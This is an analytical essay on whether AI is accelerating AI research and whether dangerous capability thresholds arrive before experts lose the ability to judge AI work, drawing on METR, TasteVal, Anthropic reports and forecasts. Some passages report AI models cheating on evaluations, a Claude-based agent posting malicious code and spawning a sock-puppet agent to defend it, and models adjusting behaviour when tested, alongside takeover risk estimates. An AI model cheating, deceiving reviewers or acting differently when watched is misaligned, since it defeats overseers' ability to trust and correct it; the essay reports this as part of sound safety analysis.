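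The horizon is an average over very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from outsiders who didn't know the project, so an employee who knew the code well might need much less time.

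In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). By May it had added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, so one extra success would raise a model's success rate on them by 20 percentage points. Understanding AI reports an even wider interval for the older Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours. In June, METR could not produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which Metavert attributes to cheating by the model.

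METR had run out of long tasks, but that doesn't mean it had run out of people who could judge the results. A program scores each task, so adding longer tasks would extend the scale. A more serious limitation is that the method requires tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced a test of six models on the organization's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that ranked highest on its capability index.

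### Do the tools make people faster?

A threshold based on pace requires measuring how much faster research goes with AI than without it. METR tried to measure this for programmers in a randomized trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI tools allowed for some tasks and forbidden for others. They took about 20% longer when they could use AI, but believed on average that it had reduced their time by about 20%.

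METR began a larger study in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the original trial were now an estimated 18% faster with AI (with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and new recruits were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). But METR (2026) considers these results unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they would have to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks for that reason. If people withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, the measured benefit will be too small. METR thought developers were probably getting more help by early 2026, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

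The trial could become harder to repeat as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it and paying them to do so will cost more.

Surveys avoid this problem, but they depend on people knowing how productive they would have been without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI, but respondents put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in ten minutes that would take a day by hand, but they would never have spent a day on it.

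Even the estimates of value are doubtful. Survey respondents recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around when AI was slowing down developers in METR's trial. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right. But METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

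### Choosing the right experiment

Research also requires deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this part of what AI researchers call research taste. It uses eight new AI research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist malicious prompts. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A second AI agent, the same one in every run, then writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. Each run gets 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

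For comparison, 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the tasks under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. If the best expert attempt needed 40 hours of computation to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

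Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and every 3 months since then. Final scores from the same runs, measured relative to the expert's, show no such acceleration and have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. One likely reason is that progress on a task slows over time, so a model that ends only slightly ahead of the expert may have matched the expert's final score many hours earlier.

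TasteVal's clear scoring also inflates the models' results. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule and the practice scores on four tasks, so that models had to judge their own progress, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had not faced that restriction, though, and with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. The models might also have done better with an equal budget, since an Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average and an expert's run $9,123.

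People could score a model's ideas without understanding them, because the score came from data the model had never seen. They could still criticize its methods. The best human researchers measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality. The classifier found no important component that was new to the literature in either these or the human submissions.

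An auditor based on Opus 5.5 examined every run for cheating, including Opus 5.5's own, and people checked the submissions it flagged. The auditor flagged no final submissions by the newest models, which is reassuring only if Opus 5.5 can recognize cheating by models as capable as itself.

### How Anthropic decided

Anthropic's early decisions about its AI research thresholds relied heavily on its staff's judgment. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the model scored near the ceiling on all of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, and heavy users reported a median productivity gain of 2x. Hjalmar Wijk of METR, in comments that wunan reposted on LessWrong, suspected that these reports were inflated and thought Anthropic had provided very little evidence to rule out an imminent acceleration.

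Anthropic relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff for the model it assessed in February 2026. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, citing the survey's size and wording and people's poor record on such questions. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

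In a poll about Mythos Preview with 130 respondents, Anthropic staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that AI would have to raise productivity by roughly ten times as much, or about 40-fold, to double overall progress. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that people working about five times as fast would be enough. If staff were right about the fourfold gain, the company was far from the threshold on Anthropic's estimate but almost there on Redwood's.

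By August, Anthropic was looking more directly at the pace of progress. Its public risk report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

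METR also made its own estimate, after more than eleven weeks of work at Anthropic with access to internal data and about 15 staff interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, such as those in METR's time-horizon measurements.

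In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. At that point, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in the filing for its stock market listing.

Experts with months of access could therefore assess the question, but they could not say whether the answer was above or below two. Few other people can check their work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even the people who saw that evidence found much of it open to several plausible interpretations.

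OpenAI has reported progress toward automated research without announcing a comparable measurement. In September, it said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. A list of completed tasks does not establish that the system has the effect on research described in OpenAI's High threshold, though it sounds similar to the mid-career engineer in that threshold.

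### Which evidence should decide?

A fourfold gain in productivity, a 2.3-fold saving in computation and a 1.9-fold speedup in progress could all be accurate. For example, a researcher may write code much faster but still wait just as long for a model to train.

More code is weak evidence of faster research. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argues that coding tools alone have therefore probably made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of code required a fixed amount of other work, such as thinking and meetings. If AI made coding instantaneous, they could spend all their time on the other work and do twice as much of it, so they would produce only twice as much code. An eightfold increase means either that the other work is less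 of a bottleneck than this example assumes or that much of the new code has little value. Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR accept the modeling.

A decision about a threshold defined by pace should rest mainly on the measured pace of progress, since every other measure has to be converted into pace, and the conversion is disputed. It should also rest on an analysis by someone outside the company, who has less to lose from an inconvenient answer. But pace takes time to measure. METR had about a year of data since October 2025, and its interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8. A company that waited until the whole interval was above two would act long after the acceleration had started.

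Benchmarks such as TasteVal can give earlier warning, because researchers can run them as soon as a model exists. Surveys can show how staff use AI and where it fails them. METR recommends asking managers about the value of their teams' work instead of asking individuals how fast they are. It also suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month to find out what they would give up to keep it, which might produce more careful answers.

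Given the uncertainty, the safer rule is to act once a doubling is plausible. That rule would have applied by August, when Anthropic acknowledged the possibility in a private report.

### What people can evaluate without a score

Most of this evidence so far concerns research with a clear measure of success. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a different kind of research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. He thinks that automating it up to the level of the best human experts would be a milestone in managing the risks of AI. The main difficulty he examines is whether people could tell good alignment research from bad.

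Carlsmith argues that the answer depends on the kind of research. In empirical work, such as testing whether a training method makes a model more honest, researchers can run an experiment, repeat it and compare the result with a prediction. Conceptual work, such as arguing that a method will still work on systems much more capable than any tested so far, has much weaker feedback, so people must judge it largely by following the argument. He therefore expects empirical alignment research to be easier to automate safely, and hopes that automating it would help people make progress on the conceptual problems.

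His distinction also applies to research on capabilities. If a system finds a way to train a model with half the computation, engineers can measure how much computation it saves, even if the system has surpassed them all. This measurement can still fail if a system learns to exploit it, or if improvements in a small experiment disappear in a large one. But a company will eventually find out, because the resulting model will disappoint its users.

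There is some evidence of how well experts can judge conceptual work today. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers compare 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and say which in each pair was better. The estimated agreement between researchers was 77%, compared with 50% by chance. Baig and colleagues reached that figure only after the researchers had discussed their disagreements and after removing judgments they did not hold strongly. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time.

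The model was worse than the researchers at predicting their preferences, so this test does not suggest that its judgment has surpassed theirs. But the test could not show this even if it were true. If a future model had better judgment than the researchers and disagreed with them in 30% of cases because they were wrong, it would score 70%, the same as a model that was wrong in those cases. Only the later success or failure of the research could distinguish the two models, and that could take years.

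Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automating alignment research could lead to disaster even if the AI systems doing it are not trying to deceive anyone. Many alignment research tasks have no clear standard of success, so these systems could produce a safety assessment that is convincing but badly wrong. Carlsmith hopes that empirical progress will help with conceptual problems. This partly answers the concern, because better experiments can expose some bad arguments, but it helps least with claims about systems that do not exist yet, since nobody can run experiments on them.

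Expert judgment therefore reaches its limit at different times for different kinds of AI research. For capability work with a clear metric, the limit probably comes well after the danger threshold. For conceptual work, experts already disagree about a quarter of the time on carefully selected cases, and nobody knows how often they are right when they agree. A system could cross the threshold through capability work that people can grade, while deciding how to respond depended partly on conceptual work that they can't. That would lengthen L, the time people need to measure the capability and respond to it.

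### When the threshold speeds up the clock

AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the time between when a system crosses the threshold and when experts can no longer judge it. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, automation produces in months the progress that would take many years at the current rate.

Suppose that at the old pace a system would cross the threshold two years before the limit of expert judgment, and that L is 13 months, as in the earlier example. If the developer prepares early and only has to finish its safeguards, L is three months. (All these figures are invented.)

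| Pace of progress | Time from D to J | If L is 13 months | If L is 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 24 months | 11 months to spare | 21 months to spare |
| 3 times the old pace | 8 months | 5 months too late | 5 months to spare |
| 10 times the old pace | 2.4 months | 10.6 months too late | 0.6 months too late |

The pace might also keep rising during the interval. Suppose it is double the old pace when the system crosses the threshold, and doubles again after each stage of progress that used to take six months. Four such stages then take 3 months, 1.5 months, about 3 weeks and about 11 days, or less than six months in total. At a constant double pace, they would take a year.

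AI could also shorten L. METR used free access to Anthropic's models during its assessment, mostly to analyze data. But much of the delay comes from negotiating access, interviewing people and waiting for new models to see whether a trend has continued. METR published its review of the July 15 models on November 5, almost four months later, when Anthropic already had newer models. At twice the old pace, AI would advance as much in that time as it used to in nearly eight months.

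### Computing power and experiments

The main reply to the feedback argument is that research needs experiments as well as researchers. Suppose half of a project's time goes into running experiments. If AI did everything else instantly but the experiments took as long as before, the project would go only twice as fast. For it to go ten times as fast, the experiments would also have to take a fifth of their former time.

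TasteVal's results matter here because choosing better experiments loosens this limit. If a compute multiplier of 2.3 cut the time researchers need for experiments by the same factor, the maximum would rise from 2 to 4.6 times the old pace. A saving found on a single chip may not carry over to the largest training runs. TasteVal also does not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, and its tasks reward careful adjustment of known methods. Progress may slow once the easier improvements run out.

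Jaffe and Sherburn describe an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues in which each one-point rise in Epoch AI's capability index must increase effective research effort by about 17% for the feedback to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimated an increase of only about 9% from reported productivity gains, but they left out research taste. On TasteVal, each point on the index also made experimental computation about 16% more effective. Adding this would make progress self-sustaining across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, if AI directed every experiment and companies spent nothing on human researchers.

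The result depends heavily on that condition. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. A few remaining human jobs could therefore matter a great deal, especially if people are slow at them.

Current evidence does not show these limits taking hold. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But it observed this at a roughly twofold acceleration, which is little evidence about whether a tenfold one is possible.

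Limits on experiments would also have to be tight for a slow response to finish in time. In the example with a two-year interval, a 13-month response finishes in time only if the pace stays below about 1.85 times the old one, and METR's central estimate for Anthropic is already slightly higher. A developer that prepared early and needed only three months could finish in time at any pace up to eight times the old one. If experiments held the pace to 4.6 times the old one, that developer would have a little over two months to spare.

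## What do forecasts say about the order?

Most AI forecasts predict the date of a single milestone, such as a system doing some job as well as a professional. Few cover both dates in the ordering claim: D, when a system crosses a danger threshold, and J, when experts can no longer grade its work.

METR (2025) came close to asking the right kind of question in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of forecasting geopolitical events, how fast AI would progress and affect society under several hypothetical scenarios. A similar survey could ask whether specialists could still grade an AI system's work when it doubled the pace of research.

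The people who have thought most about the order have mostly argued about it without giving two dates.

### Gradual progress or a jump?

Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had argued that AI would very probably kill everyone. Christiano expected AI to become useful for research, including research on making AI safe, before it became catastrophically dangerous. He thought AI systems would help in small ways, by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes, well before they could double the pace of AI research. By the time they could double it, he expected them to be able to greatly speed up safety research too.

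Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress. If Christiano was right, people should be getting valuable work from AI when it crosses that threshold. This supports the ordering claim only if people can check the work. Christiano thought they could, because in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

He also expected abilities to develop gradually. AI would improve itself by doing research much as people do, so it would get steadily better at this, with no special point at which it became "smart enough to improve itself". Training rewards impressive results, which works against any system that hides what it can do. Before one system could build molecular machines, people would have seen others do something slightly less impressive. Because AI is fast and cheap, it could transform the world well before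 its understanding was superhuman. This last reason especially supports the ordering claim, since a system could then be dangerous while experts could still follow each piece of its work.

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares expect a much more abrupt change. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), an essay they wrote with four others, argues that nothing holds AI at the human level. Computers have generally ended up doing automated tasks far better and faster than people can. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. The essay predicts that AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence, or AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity.

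According to Christiano, Yudkowsky expects AI to improve itself extremely fast before it makes superhuman contributions in other fields, and doubts that people could verify a major contribution to safety research. If Yudkowsky is right, AI would reach the dangerous threshold in AI research at almost the same time as it exceeds expert judgment there, and there would be little useful work to check before then.

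Go is good evidence that AI can pass through the human range quickly, though other skills have taken much longer. A chess program first played in a human tournament in 1967, but no computer beat the reigning world champion in a match until 1997. Go is weaker evidence about judgment, because anyone who knows the rules can count the score at the end of a game. Go programs could also improve by playing millions of games against themselves, each with a clear winner, and nobody can practice laboratory work or choosing research questions that way.

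General-purpose models have so far improved more gradually than Go programs did. By late 2026 they could solve physics problems that take specialists a day, yet none of the six that Epoch AI tested on its own work met Epoch's standard for an employee. This fits Christiano's view better. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect the jump to come with human-level generality, so gradual progress before then doesn't refute them. Christiano complained in 2022 that many of Yudkowsky's predictions apply only from some later point, which makes his record hard to assess.

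The two sides are closer on timing than this suggests. Christiano agreed that there might be little time between weak AI systems and very strong ones. He thought the world could go from feeling a large impact to being unrecognizable in years, or possibly months, and that people might not agree about the danger until it was already serious. He also listed ways judgment could fail. For example, a system might tamper with the sensors people rely on in a way they could not recognize "even if they spent a very long time examining proposed actions". The two sides mainly disagreed about whether people would get useful work from AI that they could check before it was too late.

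### What Christiano thinks now

Christiano (2026), who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, estimates in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that full automation of AI research could take anywhere from several months to several years. He thinks that within six months of full automation, AI could make more algorithmic progress than in the nearly ten years since researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

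Two months later he sounded more worried. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano, lecturing in Toronto, called an AI takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 15% from September, which allowed for the chance that developers or governments would slow development.

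He has also become less optimistic about people's ability to judge AI research. In October, Christiano predicted that large parts of AI development would soon be "extremely hard" for people to follow, so they would have to rely on AI to review other AI (Scott, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). He also told Patel that risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough for people to notice when things were starting to go wrong and respond appropriately. In other words, he expects J soon in AI research and doubts that L, the time people need to measure a danger and respond, will fit before J.

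This isn't a complete reversal. As Patel summarizes it, Christiano still hopes that AI systems will work out how to align superintelligence while AI is rapidly improving itself, which requires them to do useful work before people lose control. Checking a result can also remain easier than producing it even when people can't keep up with the checking. If AI produced ten years of research in six months, and checking took a tenth of the effort that the research would once have taken, people would have a year's worth of checking to do in half a year. (The tenth is invented.)

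People could also lose the ability to judge a system if it learns to mislead them. In 2022, Christiano thought AI would probably become superhuman at research at least as soon as at manipulating people, largely because companies train it for research. In Toronto he described a case that makes manipulation look like a nearer problem. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, then created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the code was reasonable. The agent tried to deceive a reviewer, but people discovered what it had done, so the case isn't evidence of superhuman skill at deception. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) also reports Christiano's warning that systems can detect when people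 are testing them and already adjust their behavior to what they predict an evaluator wants.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the most detailed sequence of milestones in its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. The scenario depicts AI going from the full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027 (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). Not all of the group's members expected events to move that fast. *Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten by one of the scenario's writers, suggests treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

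In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to 75%. At the 65% pace, the same sequence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

METR's study of Anthropic then persuaded the group that this was too slow. By METR's figures, Anthropic was working at 1.9 times its old pace, and AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. AI alone had therefore raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this is five months ahead of the scenario. Unless companies or governments deliberately slow development, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.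 They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Each of these milestones requires more ability than the one before, so their order follows from their definitions. The forecasts are more informative about the intervals between them. In the AI Futures Project's model, getting from automated coding to superintelligence takes a year on Kokotajlo's assumptions. It takes 1.75 years if the modelers change only the assumption about how quickly AI gets better at choosing research directions, using the value his colleague Eli Lifland prefers. If a response takes 13 months, as in the earlier example, and starts when AI automates coding, it would finish one month after superintelligence on Kokotajlo's assumptions and eight months before it with Lifland's value. Experts might lose the ability to judge AI's work well before superintelligence,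 which would leave less time to respond.

The November forecast leaves even less time. Cotra argued that Anthropic's AI had already crossed the company's threshold for AI research by then. If so, a 13-month response that began on the day of the forecast would finish in December 2027. The same forecasters give about an even chance that AI will outperform top experts at nearly everything by the end of that month. Experts may still be able to judge a system that outperforms them, but they would have little time to find out whether they can.

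The November forecast depends on uncertain models and estimates. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as 1.7-fold by November, and Lifland and colleagues have not settled on why the model was wrong. Several simpler methods now put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems because they draw on overlapping evidence, much of it from Anthropic. The earliest date, a median of February 2027, comes from keeping only the runs of the old model that match METR's estimate. If the model is wrong about how acceleration works, selecting its fastest runs won't correct that error. METR was also unsure of the total acceleration at Anthropic, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace.

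### The larger panels

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) published a study of biological risk with 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters. The participants judged that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. AI reached a critical capability in early 2025 that most of the experts had not expected before 2030.

These results are about D and suggest that it came early in biology. They don't establish that AI had crossed the developers' thresholds for helping novices, because a capability can arrive before anyone shows that novices can use it. Active Site's trial that summer did not show that they could.

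The institute also runs a much larger panel on AI in general. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey it conducted between April 20 and May 11. One question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a 90th-percentile professional did in 2025. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labor. Panelists estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year they expected that agreement if it happened.

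The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century and, assuming it does, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Someone who gave exactly the median expert answers would not reach an overall probability of 50% until about 2057. An overall 50% requires 62.5% on the experts' dates, since 62.5% of 80% is 50%, and 62.5% is halfway between their figures for 2050 and 2065.

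AGI in this sense is different from both reaching a dangerous capability threshold and exceeding expert judgment. A system could help a novice make a known pathogen while being worse at accounting than most accountants. It could also outperform 90% of professionals while the best 10% could still grade its work.

The same kind of question would be awkward for J. A majority of experts can sensibly agree that AGI exists, but they may not notice when their own judgment has failed. Predicting what a panel will say also differs from predicting what will happen, and the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its report of an earlier question because of this difference. A forecast of J would work better if it referred to a measurement, such as the first year in which specialists find fewer than half of the errors planted in a system's work.

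### Why two medians don't give an order

Comparing a median for D from one forecast with a median for J from another can be badly misleading. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman researcher in 2027, and the institute's experts expect AGI in 2050. The 23-year gap mostly reflects disagreement between the two groups. The experts would presumably put the superhuman researcher much later than 2027, and the AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass top experts soon after the superhuman researcher arrives.

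Even a single forecaster's medians don't settle which date comes first. Suppose, using invented figures, that a forecaster's estimate for D is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a median of 2027 and a standard deviation of two years, and that their estimate for J has the same spread but a median of 2029. The gap J − D then has a mean of two years, but its spread depends on whether the two dates tend to move together.

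If they are independent, the variance of the distance is 2² + 2² = 8, so its standard deviation is about 2.8 years. The chance that the distance is positive, meaning that D comes first, is about 76%. With a correlation of 0.8, surprises that bring one date forward usually bring the other forward too. The variance falls to 8 − 2 × 0.8 × 2 × 2 = 1.6 and the standard deviation to about 1.3 years, so the chance rises to 94%. If people also need a year to respond, the distance has to be more than one year:

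| How the two dates are related | Chance that D comes before J | Chance that D plus one year comes before J |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76% | 64% |
| Correlation of 0.8 | 94% | 79% |

The medians are the same throughout the table, so someone who knew only the medians could not tell whether the chance that people respond in time was closer to two in three or four in five. Greater uncertainty about the dates also lowers the chance that D comes first. If both standard deviations were four years and the dates were independent, that chance would fall from 76% to 64%.

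A high correlation between D and J seems more plausible than independence, since faster progress in AI should bring both dates forward, but it is far from certain. A government might lower a threshold, which would bring only D forward, or better tools for checking AI's work might delay only J.

The chance also falls when the claim has to hold in more than one domain. If it has a 76% chance of holding in each of biology, cyber offense and AI research, and the three outcomes are independent, it has only a 44% chance (0.76³) of holding in all three. If it must either hold in all three or fail in all three, the chance stays at 76%. So a forecaster could think the claim more likely than not in each domain and still expect it to fail in at least one.

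A panel of forecasters could estimate the probability that D comes at least a year before J, instead of estimating each date separately. Modelers like those at the AI Futures Project could count how often this happens in their simulations, but they would first have to decide what level of ability would exceed expert judgment in each domain.

### How good have the forecasters been?

The economic and technical record so far gives some reason to expect early dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less.

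| Forecast | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, score on the mathematics test FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, score on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters, combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
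| *AI 2027*, annualized revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI researchers, first solution by AI to a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's two test forecasts were higher than those of most other panelists. He attributes his early errors mainly to uncertainty about whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often chose a figure halfway between that trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued.

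The institute's panel made a similar mistake in its latest survey. The median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output so far. In biology, the specialists and forecasters surveyed before Active Site's trial greatly overestimated how many beginners would complete the central tasks, with or without AI. Forecasters may therefore underestimate how quickly AI will improve on tests and overestimate how quickly people will put it to use. If so, a threshold defined by a test score would come earlier than they expect, while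 one defined by help to novices might come later.

None of this establishes which date comes first. If forecasters underestimate AI progress generally, both D and J will come earlier than predicted. Their order can stay the same while the time between D and J shrinks, so a response that would have fit in the longer gap may finish too late.

Mathematics is an exception because a program can check a formal proof. AI solved a major open problem about 28 years before the median researcher expected. Faster progress meant that AI outperformed mathematicians sooner, but they can still verify its results. Evaluators in cyber offense can similarly check an exploit by running it. Conceptual work on AI safety has no such check, so if AI improves at it sooner than forecast, experts will probably also lose the ability to judge that work sooner than forecast.

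## Do uneven capabilities break the ordering?

Real AI systems are far above people at some skills and below them at others, so they may not follow the order expected on a single scale, where a system becomes dangerous before it becomes too good for experts to judge. A system might exceed expert judgment in most of the skills a dangerous task requires but still be too bad at one of them to do the task. If that skill then improved, the system would cross the danger threshold when experts were already unable to judge most of its work.

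GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in cyber offense, has very uneven capabilities. *TuringSpace* (2026) tests models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. The models clicked and dragged accurately, but they often misread the screen, including the results of their own actions.

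This weakness in spatial vision didn't keep Astra from breaking into simulated networks, because that task hardly requires it. Unevenness is a problem for the ordering claim only when a model is strong in some of the skills that a particular dangerous task requires and weak in others.

### The jagged frontier

In a 2023 working paper, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the term "jagged technological frontier". Two tasks that seem equally hard to people can fall on opposite sides of this frontier, so that AI does one well and fails at the other. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) describes their experiment, in which 758 management consultants worked with or without GPT-4. On a product development exercise, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 32% higher. On a brand strategy case, GPT-4 handled the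 numbers correctly but missed a clue in the interview notes. Consultants without AI got that case right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those who had also received a short introduction to prompting.

Many consultants would have done better on the second case by ignoring GPT-4, but they followed it to the wrong conclusion. So people can misjudge a system that is worse than they are if its answers are convincing. The consultants were trying to finish a job and weren't grading GPT-4 carefully, so this doesn't show that they had reached the limit of expert judgment. But they also had no obvious way to tell whether a task was within GPT-4's abilities, and evaluators may not have one either.

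Recent models fail at simple tasks less often, but they still fail at some surprising ones. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly. The same five answered all the variants correctly on every repeated try for an average of 85.8% of families. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

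These figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. But even a small error rate matters in long tasks. If a system has a 97% chance of getting each step right, independent of the other steps, it completes 16 steps without a mistake only about 61% of the time. That error rate is a serious handicap in a laboratory, where one mistake can ruin a week's work, and a smaller one in a cyberattack, where the system can often try again.

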